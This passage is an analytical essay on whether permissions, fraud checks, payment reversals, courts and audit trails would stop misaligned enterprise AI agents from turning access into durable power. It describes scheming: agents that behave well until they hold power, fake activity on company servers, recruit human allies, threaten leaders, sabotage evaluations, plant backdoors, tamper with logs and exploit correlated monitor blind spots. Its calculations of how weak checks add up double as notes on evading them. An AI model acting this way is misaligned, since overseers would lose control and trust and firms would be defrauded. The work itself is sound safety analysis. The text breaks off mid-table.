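# Institutional friction as a limit on takeover through enterprise AI agents

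## Enterprise agents and what a takeover through them would require

An enterprise agent is an AI system that can act in an organisation's software, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. The organisation gives the agent credentials, which are logins much like those of staff, and tools, which connect it to mail, databases, accounting packages and sometimes payment systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. It lists office work, security monitoring and software deployment among the expected uses in companies. The AI developer Anthropic defines an agent more simply in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*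 (2026), as an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

Some theorists of AI takeover see this access as a route to power, since an agent with a login does not have to break in. Skeptics reply that a company's money and machines are protected by institutional friction, meaning the permissions, checks, delays, reversals and legal remedies that make it harder to turn an action into a lasting gain. The two sides disagree about whether an agent can turn access into durable power, which is control over money, property, computers, people or force that lasts even after others discover it and try to take it back.

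### An agent in accounts payable

Accounts payable is the part of a finance department that receives, checks and pays suppliers' invoices. Microsoft offers an agent for this work inside Business Central, its accounting software. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent monitors a designated mailbox and extracts the amounts, dates and line items from PDF invoices that arrive there. It then looks for the supplier in the company's vendor list, using tax registration numbers, names and addresses, and past transactions. It suggests a ledger account for each line and writes a draft purchase invoice.

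The agent can read the mailbox, the vendor list, the chart of accounts and the transaction history. It can write drafts, and it can create vendor records if a supervisor tells it to, but it cannot pay anyone. Microsoft treats creating a vendor and turning a draft into an invoice as high-risk actions that need a person's approval.

The vendor record deserves the most attention, because creating a false supplier with a real bank account is an obvious way to steal from a payables department. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* says that a vendor record created by the agent stays blocked until a person unblocks it, usually after staff have called the supplier's finance department. According to the same page, firms will eventually be able to make some of the agent's review steps optional. The page also says that the agent works without a fixed script, moving through the program's screens,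 choosing buttons and filling in fields as a human user would. It is therefore constrained mainly by the permissions an administrator has given it.

Other products also make payments. Ramp, which sells bill-payment software, has a feature that creates a virtual card for the exact amount of an eligible invoice, enters the card details in the supplier's portal on the due date and then matches the transaction to the bill, with no manual step. Bills that Ramp's software creates automatically must still go through the customer's own approvers. SAP's *Accounts Payable Assistant* both triggers payments and verifies suppliers' bank accounts. A finance department would normally want different people doing those two jobs because of segregation of duties, the rule that no one actor may request, approve and carry out the same transaction. Whether two software agents count as two actors depends on how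 similar their mistakes are.

Software and the law have different rules for whose authority an agent uses. On Microsoft's identity platform, an agent can work on behalf of a signed-in user, with access only to what that user may access, or it can run unattended under its own identity. The Payables Agent has its own user identity in Business Central, so the logs attribute its actions to it rather than to a clerk.

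When an agent pays with a company's money, the law often treats the payment as the company's own. A legal alert on Mondaq explains that under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs commercial payment orders in the United States, a bank and its customer may agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it. An agent's permissions (what the software lets it do) can be much broader than its mandate (what the company asked it to do), so a payment outside the mandate but within the permissions can still count as the company's own.

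Companies try to close that gap with least privilege, the rule that an actor gets only the access its current task needs. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to apply this rule to an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment what it will need to do.

### Misalignment, takeover and harm

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. The paper reviews 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rates loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that grades the strength and direction of the evidence but does not give a probability. The argument about friction assumes that the agents are misaligned and considers what they could get, because a safeguard that works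 only on well-behaved agents is of little use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Takeover is narrower because it requires AI systems to end up in control themselves. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky sets the threshold at people being "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". The safety report names three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the systems access and opportunity. Enterprise agents matter to the debate because their deployment could meet the third condition.

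An agent can cause serious harm without turning its access into durable power. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places scenarios on two separate axes: severity, or how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, or how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. An agent that wipes a ledger or pays a thousand invoices to the wrong suppliers may ruin a company, but it holds nothing afterwards and the company can switch it off. An agent that had rented servers through a front company would be much closer to durable power, even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

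Persistence in this sense also differs somewhat from durability, because a harm can continue without any AI or human controlling it. But damage counts towards takeover when the threat of it makes people obey, or when it disables whoever would have taken the assets back.

### The steps of conversion

Conversion means turning access held on someone else's behalf into lasting power of one's own. It has five steps, which the example of an AI agent that handles accounts payable can illustrate.

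1. The agent holds access: the mailbox, the vendor list, the right to draft invoices and, in some products, a means of payment.
2. It acts outside its mandate. It might enter a shell company as a vendor and draft an invoice for services that nobody delivered.
3. It gains something. The payment arrives in an account whose holder will follow the agent's instructions, which already supposes a human accomplice, a dupe or a company with a person behind it.
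4. It keeps the gain after the firm has discovered what happened.
5. It uses the gain to affect the physical world or to compel people, for example by buying machines and the premises to run them in, or by paying people to do what it cannot.

A takeover requires the fifth step, which an ordinary embezzler can skip, and must carry it out on a larger scale than the money taken through any single payables ledger would fund.

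Each kind of friction bears on a particular step:

| Friction | Step it should block | What it looks like in accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Acting outside the mandate | The agent can draft an invoice but not post it, and a new vendor stays blocked |
| Fraud detection | Gaining something | Software flags a duplicate invoice or an unusual amount before payment |
| Reversal | Keeping the gain | The payer or its bank cancels the payment |
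| Legal unwinding | Keeping the gain | A court sets aside the contract or orders the money back |
| Audit trail | Keeping the gain, by exposing how the agent got it | The log shows who created the vendor and who approved the invoice |
| Need for physical action | Using the gain | Somebody has to sign a lease, install the machines and turn up for work |

Reversal and legal unwinding both depend on an audit trail (a record of who did what, when and under whose authority), because nobody tries to recover a payment that looks legitimate. The audit trail doesn't block anything by itself. Reversal is possible only before the point of finality, after which neither the payer nor the payer's bank can cancel the payment. Legal unwinding is still possible after that point, but someone has to find a defendant or an asset within a court's jurisdiction.

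An agent might also gain things other than money. A company can revoke a stolen password, but it cannot recall a copied file, and no court can make an employee forget a promise or a threat. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled as irreversible, but that figure covers single actions and does not measure what a series of reversible actions could lead to.

Skeptics can use this sequence to calculate the chance of a complete conversion by an agent that already has access. If *p*₂ to *p*₅ are its chances of passing each of the four later steps, given that it has passed the ones before, that chance is *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅. If each is one in ten (a number chosen only for illustration), one attempt in 10,000 succeeds.

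An attempt that has passed one check may be more likely to pass the next. Forged paperwork good enough to get a false vendor past the approver may well satisfy the fraud check and the auditor too. If the chance of passing the first check stays at one in ten and the chances for the other three rise to one in two, one attempt in 80 passes all four. This is called correlated failure, which means that several checks miss the same thing more often than they would if they were independent. Much of the disagreement about friction is over how much correlated failure to expect.

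### One firm, many firms, and the developer

The case for friction looks very strong when there is one agent in one firm. The agent has only the access its employer gives it, while the bank, the supplier, the court and the police are outside its reach and have no reason to take its side. The firm's own controls also limit how much the agent could take. For example, a virtual card issued for a single invoice is worth no more than that invoice. A misaligned agent is roughly in the position of a dishonest clerk, and the question is how well the firm has set its permissions and whether anyone is monitoring it.

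When many firms use copies of one model, even an attempt that is unlikely to succeed can be repeated many times. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts give about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. But repetition also raises the risk of discovery. If each attempt carries even a 1% risk of exposing the model, exposure is nearly certain over 10,000 attempts, and the developer and its customers can then withdraw the model everywhere. Having many copies therefore helps the agents only if the copies can act before people respond, pool gains that would be trivial separately, or sit on both sides of a check, such as in the buyer's payables department and the bank's fraud team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents which share a base model or tools may show correlated failures, though it adds that evidence from deployed systems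 is still limited. Karnofsky argues that AIs spread throughout the economy could wait for an opportunity and then act together.

In the third setting, the direction comes from inside the company that develops the model. AI developers now use large numbers of their own agents to write research code, run experiments and check one another's work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that a misaligned agent among them would be in an insider's position. It could influence training so that the next model shares its misalignment or contains a backdoor (a hidden trigger for behaviour the developer did not intend), and it could sabotage the evaluations that would have revealed this. Customers would then install the compromised model and give it credentials, so the insider would not have to steal any.

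Most of the friction in the table hardly applies at that stage, because there is no payment for a bank to stop and no transfer for a court to undo. The main obstacle left is the developer's own review, and people do very little of it directly. Pistillo and colleagues report, based on Anthropic's disclosures, that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them, which they put at 0.0001% of the activity or less. That percentage understates the oversight, since the monitors cover far more than people do, and people still set the overall research direction and make the consequential decisions about training and release.

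Influence over a training run also does not by itself give an agent durable power. A developer that found the tampering could withdraw the model, and the compromised copies would still have to gain resources in customers' firms, keep them and use them. Banks, courts and landlords could again get in the way, but an agent at the developer might have shaped both the compromised agents and the models that monitor them.

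## The case that institutional checks are enough

Skeptics of takeover through enterprise agents argue that companies, banks and courts deal with dishonest people every day, and that the checks that restrain those people will mostly restrain dishonest software too. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made this case in mid-2025 in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI. Earlier that year, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

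### Supervising agents the way companies supervise people

Lee was answering a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that competition might force companies to cut back on human checks of AI decisions. He thinks companies have an easier option, which is to give agents the routine work and leave the larger decisions to people. Any employee may pursue goals of their own, and organisations have many techniques for limiting the damage.

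His recommended techniques do not include asking a person to approve every step. When he tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it requested permission before running potentially harmful commands. He often didn't understand what a command was for, grew tired of the requests and gave blanket permission for many common ones. He puts more trust in restricting the agent to the directory it was working in. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules apply the same idea more strictly by running each copy of the agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the user's real one.

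Lee argues that least privilege suits agents better than it suits people. An employee does many different things in a week, so limiting her to the minimum access would keep getting in her way. With an agent, the company can start a fresh copy for each task, give it only the files that the task requires, and delete it if the result is poor. He says those files usually don't need to include real user data. A copy that exists for an hour and sees only one task's files has very little it could use to gain power.

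This works best for programming, where an agent can finish its work before anything reaches a customer. An accounts payable agent has to read the real mailbox and the real vendor list, and it can't pay vendors from inside a sandbox. For work like that, the case depends more on the second half of Lee's argument, that organisations split important decisions into proposal, review and execution. Software teams keep every version of their code so that they can undo changes. They also run automated tests, have an experienced developer read each proposed change, and may release it to 1% of users first. Architects draw up blueprints before anyone builds a factory, and medical researchers submit a protocol before they enrol patients.

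Lee doesn't expect faster agents to displace the review, because physical work usually limits how quickly a plan can be carried out. If an agent designs a factory in five minutes and builders need a year to construct it, a month of review adds relatively little time. The reviewers also know things the agent doesn't. A chief executive who sees the blueprint may realise that she left a requirement out of her instructions, and a contractor may remember a conversation that nobody wrote down.

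The argument from speed is convincing for the last step of conversion, where an agent would have to acquire premises and machines, but much less so for payments, which take seconds and involve no memo beforehand. One reader of Understanding AI raised a related objection, that bodyguards and soldiers cannot wait for a committee. Lee accepted that combat is among the harder cases. He expects armed forces to let machines make tactical choices while generals keep deciding how many drones to send and where.

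He also accepts that agents can scheme. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that several leading models would sometimes lie or try to disable oversight when their instructions gave them conflicting goals. Lee regards this as a familiar problem, since executives also make self-interested decisions and companies have boards, auditors and approval rules partly for that reason. He expects organisations to learn where they have trusted AI too much, as the legal profession did after some lawyers got into trouble for filing AI-written briefs they hadn't checked. But those errors came to light quickly because an opponent or a judge had a reason to look up the citations, whereas a firm may take a year to discover a well-forged invoice and learn from it.

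### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute that capability has to turn into power. In their account, many people who worry about superintelligence have given up on preventing that and hope instead to align systems that will become powerful anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, and in effect claim that institutions can do so.

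They therefore put the main defences "downstream" of the model, in the systems and institutions its outputs must pass through before they do damage. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud. A mail filter, a browser that blocks malicious sites and an employee with some security training can each stop the attack regardless of who wrote the email or why. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to work when the attack comes from a misaligned AI. For an enterprise agent, the equivalent would be a bank that holds an unusual payment whether a clerk or a program ordered it.

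Like Lee, they doubt that having a person approve every action would work. That person would either approve everything without real scrutiny or slow the system so much that a less safe competitor wins. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person when there is unexpected behaviour, and circuit breakers, which halt a process automatically once it crosses a set threshold. (Stock exchanges tightened theirs after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.) They also suggest designing software so that people can reverse an agent's changes, and having simpler, more reliable AI systems monitor more capable ones. Existing financial controls and safety regulations add further layers of protection.

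*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a newsletter post from September 2025, argues that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. It also says that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The first claim seems right but incomplete. A bank does not raise a customer's payment limit just because the customer's software has become more capable. But more capable software may still find a way around the limit, for example by splitting a payment or deceiving the person who can raise it, so the strength of an external check depends partly on the capability of the system it is meant to limit.

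### How weak checks add up

Neither Lee nor Narayanan and Kapoor put numbers on their argument, but a simple calculation shows why layers of weak checks could be enough. Suppose every illicit action has to pass three checks, each of which catches only 1.7% of what reaches it. Together they expose about 5% of illicit actions, because 1 − 0.983³ ≈ 0.05. An agent that needs only one illicit action will probably get away with it. If it needs 100, and the chances of exposure are independent, the probability that all of them stay hidden is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

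The calculation assumes that the company responds to exposure by stopping the agent. A company might instead put a false invoice down to a software error, correct it and let the agent carry on. If only one exposure in five leads anyone to stop the agent, the risk per action falls from 5% to 1%, and the agent's prospects improve a great deal:

| Illicit actions needed | Chance of completing them if every exposure stops the agent | Chance if one exposure in five does |
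|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

An audit that finds the fraud after the money can no longer be recovered still counts as exposure in the formula, but it may not reduce the agent's gains.

The assumption that each action has an independent chance of being caught may not hold, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose a firm's monitoring either always misses a certain kind of fraud or catches it 10% of the time, and the two cases are equally likely. The average risk per action is still 5%, but the chance of completing 100 actions unseen is about 50%, because in half the cases the monitoring misses the fraud however often the agent repeats it. Monitors built on the same AI model as the agent could well share such a blind spot. Skeptics can reply that the best checks belong to different parties and work in different ways. A supplier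 who hasn't been paid will complain whatever the buyer's software shows, and a landlord who wants to meet the tenant is using a check that doesn't depend on software.

The calculation also depends on the assumption that takeover requires many illicit actions. That is plausible for gaining anything like durable power, since an agent limited to paying single invoices would have to make many payments, then open accounts, hire people and rent buildings in view of strangers. The assumption fails for a plan that depends on one or two decisive acts, such as copying a valuable file. It also fails for a plan consisting largely of permitted actions, because no check exists to catch those.

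### The agent that behaves well until it has power

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an organisation will want to see a system perform reliably in less critical work before giving it an important role. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. A system with that flaw would never be given a job in which the flaw could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this screening as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology.

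The argument works against a misaligned agent that is clumsy enough to reveal its misalignment. It does not obviously work against deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and early use and turns harmful once it has enough power. Such an agent would do its assigned tasks, obey the law and be promoted.

Suppose a company believes there is a one in ten chance that the model it is considering is deceptive. If an honest model and a deceptive one would both pass every trial, a thousand clean trials leave that chance at one in ten. But if the company adds a test that exposes a deceptive model 90% of the time and never accuses an honest one, a pass lowers the chance to 0.01 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.1%. A good record is therefore reassuring only to the extent that a deceptive model would have had trouble producing it. The remaining 1.1% is the chance that all of the company's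 agents are deceptive, since they are copies of the same model.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer this objection by saying that deception is an engineering problem, though an important one. Developers already test for it, and they can use better AI to detect deception as well as to commit it. Defenders can also look inside a model, which a manager cannot do with an employee. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the value of this depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpretability (research into what a model's internal workings represent). If all of these measures fail, the downstream defences remain.

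This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on the detection tests and the later checks rather than on the proving ground. Those later checks may be weaker by then, because companies reward a good record by removing approvals. Microsoft plans to allow this for some of the review steps for its payables agent. A deceptive agent that performed well for two years would then face fewer of the checks meant to catch it. Skeptics can still point out that a company's bank need not share the company's trust in its agent, and that an agent that waits may be replaced by a newer model before it has a chance to act.

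### What the skeptics take for granted

Lee limits his claim to the scenario in which AI gradually gains power because people delegate more and more to it. He takes the danger of AI-designed viruses seriously. He does not really believe in superintelligence or fast takeoffs, so he sets aside the scenario in which one AI rapidly improves itself until it is stronger than all of humanity combined.

A reader of Understanding AI thought this admission belonged at the top of the article. The reader argued that a sandbox holds only an AI that cannot hack its way out, and that human approval protects only against an AI that cannot persuade people to approve its plans, perhaps simply by producing very good ones for a long time. Lee replied that he doesn't share the intuition that intelligence overcomes all obstacles, and that knowledge, relationships, physical resources and infrastructure matter relatively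 more. The objection about sandboxes has since become harder to dismiss. After an OpenAI agent under test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the security specialist Joshua Saxe told Scientific American that models had become capable enough for failed tests to spill into real systems. The damage disclosed at that point was limited, which is roughly what one would expect from Lee's view of relationships and physical resources.

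Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for continued AI progress but assumes that people can keep up with it. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. They predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, every check that relies on a human reviewer becomes weaker. They also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. That is a large exclusion for a debate about takeover, since force is one form of durable power. They allow for one civilian exception as well, a company so large that a failure of its AI could do catastrophic harm before the market or a regulator could punish it. Their example is an agent that controls almost every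 consumer device, though they say the concentration of power would be the bigger problem in that case.

Their 2026 statements keep the framework but are clearer about its limits. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May, concedes that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI slowly and carefully. It says schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It still favours resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over restrictions on who may have powerful models, but it describes the US government's record of building resilience as underwhelming. The concession is about human attackers, but it also applies to any agent that has got beyond its employer's systems, because that agent too can then pick the least defended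 target.

Narayanan discussed agents in more detail in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He said that for now an agent can have only two of three properties, which are being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without a person. He cited a study of models that three leading companies released over roughly two years. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability, which includes giving the same result every time and failing in ways that people can repair, improved by only five or ten percentage points. This helps the skeptics in a way that Narayanan did not mention, since an agent that is erratic at paying invoices would presumably be erratic at a fraud with 100 steps. But the limit describes which deployments work well and doesn't stop companies from trying others. Narayanan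 noted that many had rushed to automate business processes anyway and were now discovering the consequences.

Narayanan also said that the framework holds unless a discontinuity intervenes, such as AI that improves itself, though he does not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence automatically. He rejected a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people, calling it dystopian even if the systems are aligned. He said that preventing it would take hard work, policy and politics, and did not claim that existing institutions would prevent it by themselves.

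## The case that many coordinated AIs would get past them

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes considers hundreds of millions of misaligned AIs working together, a situation the skeptics mostly leave aside. He summarises the older argument that a superintelligent AI could invent overpowering weapons or manipulate people at will, but his main argument doesn't rely on it. He instead assumes that each AI has roughly the abilities of a skilled person. This makes his argument a better test of institutional friction than most takeover stories, because an AI that could outthink everyone could presumably get past auditors as well.

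### From human-level AI to a headquarters

The first step is a model that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Karnofsky supposes it arrives around 2036, based on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power such a model would need. He doesn't argue for the date and says a later one would only make his numbers larger.

In the second step, Karnofsky calculates how many copies could run. He assumes that training takes about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for a year each, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's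 central estimate, and using hers without changing the training figure would cut the number of copies to 30 million. He notes that using her central estimates for everything would give a higher total, because training would also take more computing power. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so their number could reach billions.

Companies then deploy the AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable. The AIs take part in high-level business decisions and perhaps operate vehicles, robots and military drones. Their employers keep widening their permissions, so the AIs don't have to break out of narrow ones at this stage.

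Meanwhile the AIs mostly behave well. A few get caught stealing, lying or exploiting security holes, but the world carries on using AI. Karnofsky compares them to people who avoid isolated, doomed attacks on their government and wait for a chance to revolt together. Waiting limits the risk of exposure, which grows with each illicit action. But the AIs can't wait for ever, because people who realised what was happening could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs therefore need somewhere safe before they act openly.

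Karnofsky calls this place an "AI headquarters", meaning property the AIs control, where they can run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. He suggests several ways to get one:

- The AIs could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. They would give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and buy property.
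- They could threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs.
- They could exploit security holes in a company's servers to create what he calls "fakery". The company would see its AIs hard at work on profitable projects while they were really using its server farm as their headquarters, or sending money out to set one up elsewhere.
- If they already operated enough military equipment, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

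Once established, the headquarters makes money and expands. It might eventually have enough weapons and allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

| Step | Friction it must defeat | Argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI exists in hundreds of millions of copies | None | The AI is assumed; the number comes from a calculation |
| Companies give the AIs wide access | Task scope | Argued, from the profit in doing so |
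| The AIs behave well until an opening comes | Audit trail | Assumed, with revolutions as an analogy |
| Human allies rent servers and buy property | Fraud detection; need for physical action | Argued briefly, by listing ways to recruit them |
| The AIs fake their activity on company servers | Audit trail | Argued, from a general impression that security holes are widespread |
| The AIs sign contracts and send money themselves | Fraud detection; reversal | Assumed, in a footnote |
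| The headquarters survives discovery | Legal unwinding | Asserted, because the property would officially belong to people and might later be too dangerous to attack |

The argument is weakest on transfers of money and property. Karnofsky says an AI could digitally sign an agreement and wire the funds from a bank account or pay in cryptocurrency, as long as someone was willing to deal with it. He doesn't consider whether the bank would stop the wire or a court would set aside the agreement. He also points out that nobody has to appear in person to rent server time from Amazon, but Amazon houses the servers and can switch them off, so renting alone doesn't provide property that is safe from shutdown.

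His account of human allies is more convincing. If an ally runs a trading firm on strategies that an AI devised, the firm earns its profits from willing counterparties, and banks have no reason to reverse the payments. Friction designed to recover stolen money would therefore be much less effective. The AI's employer might have a claim to the strategies, but it would first have to discover that someone outside the company had them.

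### Numbers and coordination

Karnofsky's argument depends on the AIs being both numerous and coordinated. He argues that so many AIs could earn as much as the human economy, do vast amounts of research and overwhelm the people who work on computer security. But 300 million AIs with conflicting aims, or with no wish to help one another, would be more like a large workforce with some dishonest members than a takeover force, and the skeptics think institutions can handle that problem.

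The Cold Takes essay assumes coordination: people, for some strange reason, keep designing AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky says only that the AIs would have many ways to communicate, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. He considers the objection that AIs held by different companies and governments would balance one another, and calls it a reasonable reply to many horror stories. He thinks it fails here because the AIs that people turned to for help would also be working against them. For example, a security agent asked to find the intruders would report that there were none.

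He also describes a version with very few AIs. If people deliberately used only a small part of the world's computing power for human-level AI, a single AI could hack into enough servers to copy itself, recruit some allies and start making money. From outside, it might look like a group of people renting servers to run a trading business. This version doesn't need large numbers or coordination at the beginning, but the AI would have to get past the verification checks of every bank and landlord with none of those checks compromised. It would therefore face close to the friction the skeptics describe.

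In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to explain the coordination that Karnofsky assumes. He asked his audience to picture a world in which AIs design and run factories and data centres, write most code, handle complicated litigation and make most trades. They also do most of the monitoring of other AIs and much of ordinary law enforcement. One badly behaved AI is generally not a problem in such a world, because the others oppose it or alert people. Rebelling makes sense for an AI only if the rest will rebel too, so two situations can be stable, as before a human revolt or coup. Either every AI stays in line because it expects the others to crush a rebel, or no AI is deterred because each expects the others to join.

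A simple formula shows why the choice to join depends on expectations, though Christiano doesn't use one. Suppose an AI would gain *G* from a successful takeover and lose *L* from a failed one, compared with carrying on as before. If *p* is the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If *L* is four times *G*, the AI should join only when it is more than 80% sure of success. But *p* depends largely on how many others join, so each AI has reason to wait until it expects enough of the others to do so.

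Christiano suggests that a war could tip the balance toward a takeover by making it harder for people to notice and respond to problems. A few early defections could also draw in more AIs by making success look likelier, and the AIs might tell each other when they think it is time to act. The skeptics' checks still deter rebellion, because friction that AIs don't control keeps *p* down even if many AIs would like to rebel, and an AI that sounds out another one risks being reported. Both deterrents weaken as AIs run more of those checks themselves.

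The talk also gives reason to doubt that organisations will learn from small failures. When developers penalise a model for bad behaviour, it may learn to behave well or to avoid only the bad behaviour that people are likely to catch. Christiano said it was unclear which would happen. He put the probability of the outcomes he described in the tens of percent rather than calling them very likely, and thought that people would probably have been fine if every deep-learning system had turned on them in 2023.

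### The critique of the 2036 scenario

In a published critique, one writer takes Karnofsky's date seriously and considers what the world of 2036 would be like. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of that year's world output. The writer therefore expects governments to direct and pay for much of the work, with the United States and China competing over chips, raw materials and territory. Governments might put the first human-level AIs to work in mines, drones and weapons research before using them for commercial science.

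The critic also doubts that anyone could use hundreds of millions of new workers within a year or so. Somebody would have to define their jobs and arrange them into teams. Turning their research into products would require prototypes, trials and regulatory approval, while competitors lobbied to slow the company down. Karnofsky leaves out this kind of institutional friction, which restricts honest growth as well as theft. The critic still finds an AI takeover plausible and doesn't think it needs so many workers.

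The critique makes the headquarters in Karnofsky's scenario easier to believe. A government that feared spies and missiles might build a fortified site for its AI, with its own power supply and an isolated staff. A population of misaligned AIs could then use the site to protect itself from oversight, without having to buy anything or deceive a landlord.

Parts of this have reasonable answers. Computing gets cheaper, and a developer that could raise the money to train an unproven model could probably raise as much again to run one that worked. Karnofsky's version with few AIs doesn't require anyone to manage a huge workforce. His essay offers less on coordination. The critic thinks near-identical models would understand each other well, but that small differences in training might still divide them. Models built by similar methods may well end up with similar goals, which makes cooperation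 more likely but not necessarily reliable enough for a conspiracy.

### Takeovers that don't need a headquarters

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a takeover in which institutions keep operating but stop serving people. In its first part, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers mislead them about what the money achieves. The harm resembles familiar problems such as corporate lobbying, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, and a court or an auditor would have little to act on.

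The second part concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Early on they gain it by being useful and appearing harmless. Christiano compares efforts to suppress them to an immune system. These efforts work only while whoever is doing the suppressing understands more than the AI being suppressed. Once people need AI to keep up, the AI they rely on may also seek influence. Occasionally an automated corporation may "take the money and run", or an automated police system may seize resources to prevent its own shutdown. If people handle these small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to act.

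People could lose control through correlated failure, when a war, disaster or cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail and people can't recover without them. They could also lose it quietly. A general might give an order that the automated army ignores, then find that the systems meant to respond to the mutiny ignore him too. No one has to acquire property in this account, because the AIs already have influence within institutions. A comment under the post warns against reading the account as a takeover without force, since AIs that people could not remove would still have to control or create military power.

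Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical cascade in which no AI wants power. When an internet service fails, companies' agents all try to rent servers elsewhere, other cloud firms' agents mistake the requests for an attack, and the extra demand for electricity leads utilities' agents to impose blackouts. Major financial institutions have procedures that keep them out of the turmoil. The story supports both Christiano's point about correlated failure and the skeptics' point that an institution can prepare for it.

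Accounts from 2026 assume much more capable AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million members, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, though he rejects the view that AI will inevitably make that choice. He answers the objection that it has no body by pointing to existing robots and self-driving cars, and to how often people act for someone they have never met. He allows that waiting for the physical world or other software to respond may slow it down.

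AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario set in 2027, describes the part institutions play in more detail. An agent updating a hospital network's medication software removes a safety check, and four patients die. The developer finds from the agent's logs that it knew the risk, and withdraws the agent from the market. Congress then passes a law requiring developers to hand over their frontier models for government testing. Later the president orders the shutdown of Agent-4, a more powerful misaligned model, even though it has tampered with its logs and left the test results ambiguous.

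So far the friction works much as skeptics would predict. Agent-4 regards escaping alone as a last resort, because it would have little computing power and no powerful allies. It survives because it has let Chinese hackers steal a copy. The copy allies with a misaligned Chinese model, then publishes itself online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. American courts and regulators can't stop another state from running it. In this story, the agents deployed in companies provide the warning, while the takeover attempt goes through a rival developer and foreign governments.

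Other accounts make broader claims. *Catastrophe through Chaos* predicts that society will fail to coordinate because its institutions are poorly equipped for rapid AI progress. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* says that such a takeover becomes possible once AIs have certain dangerous capabilities, and this condition does not include the strength of the institutions around them.

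### Where the two sides part

The disagreement comes down to six points.

| Point in dispute | The case for friction | The case for takeover |
|---|---|---|
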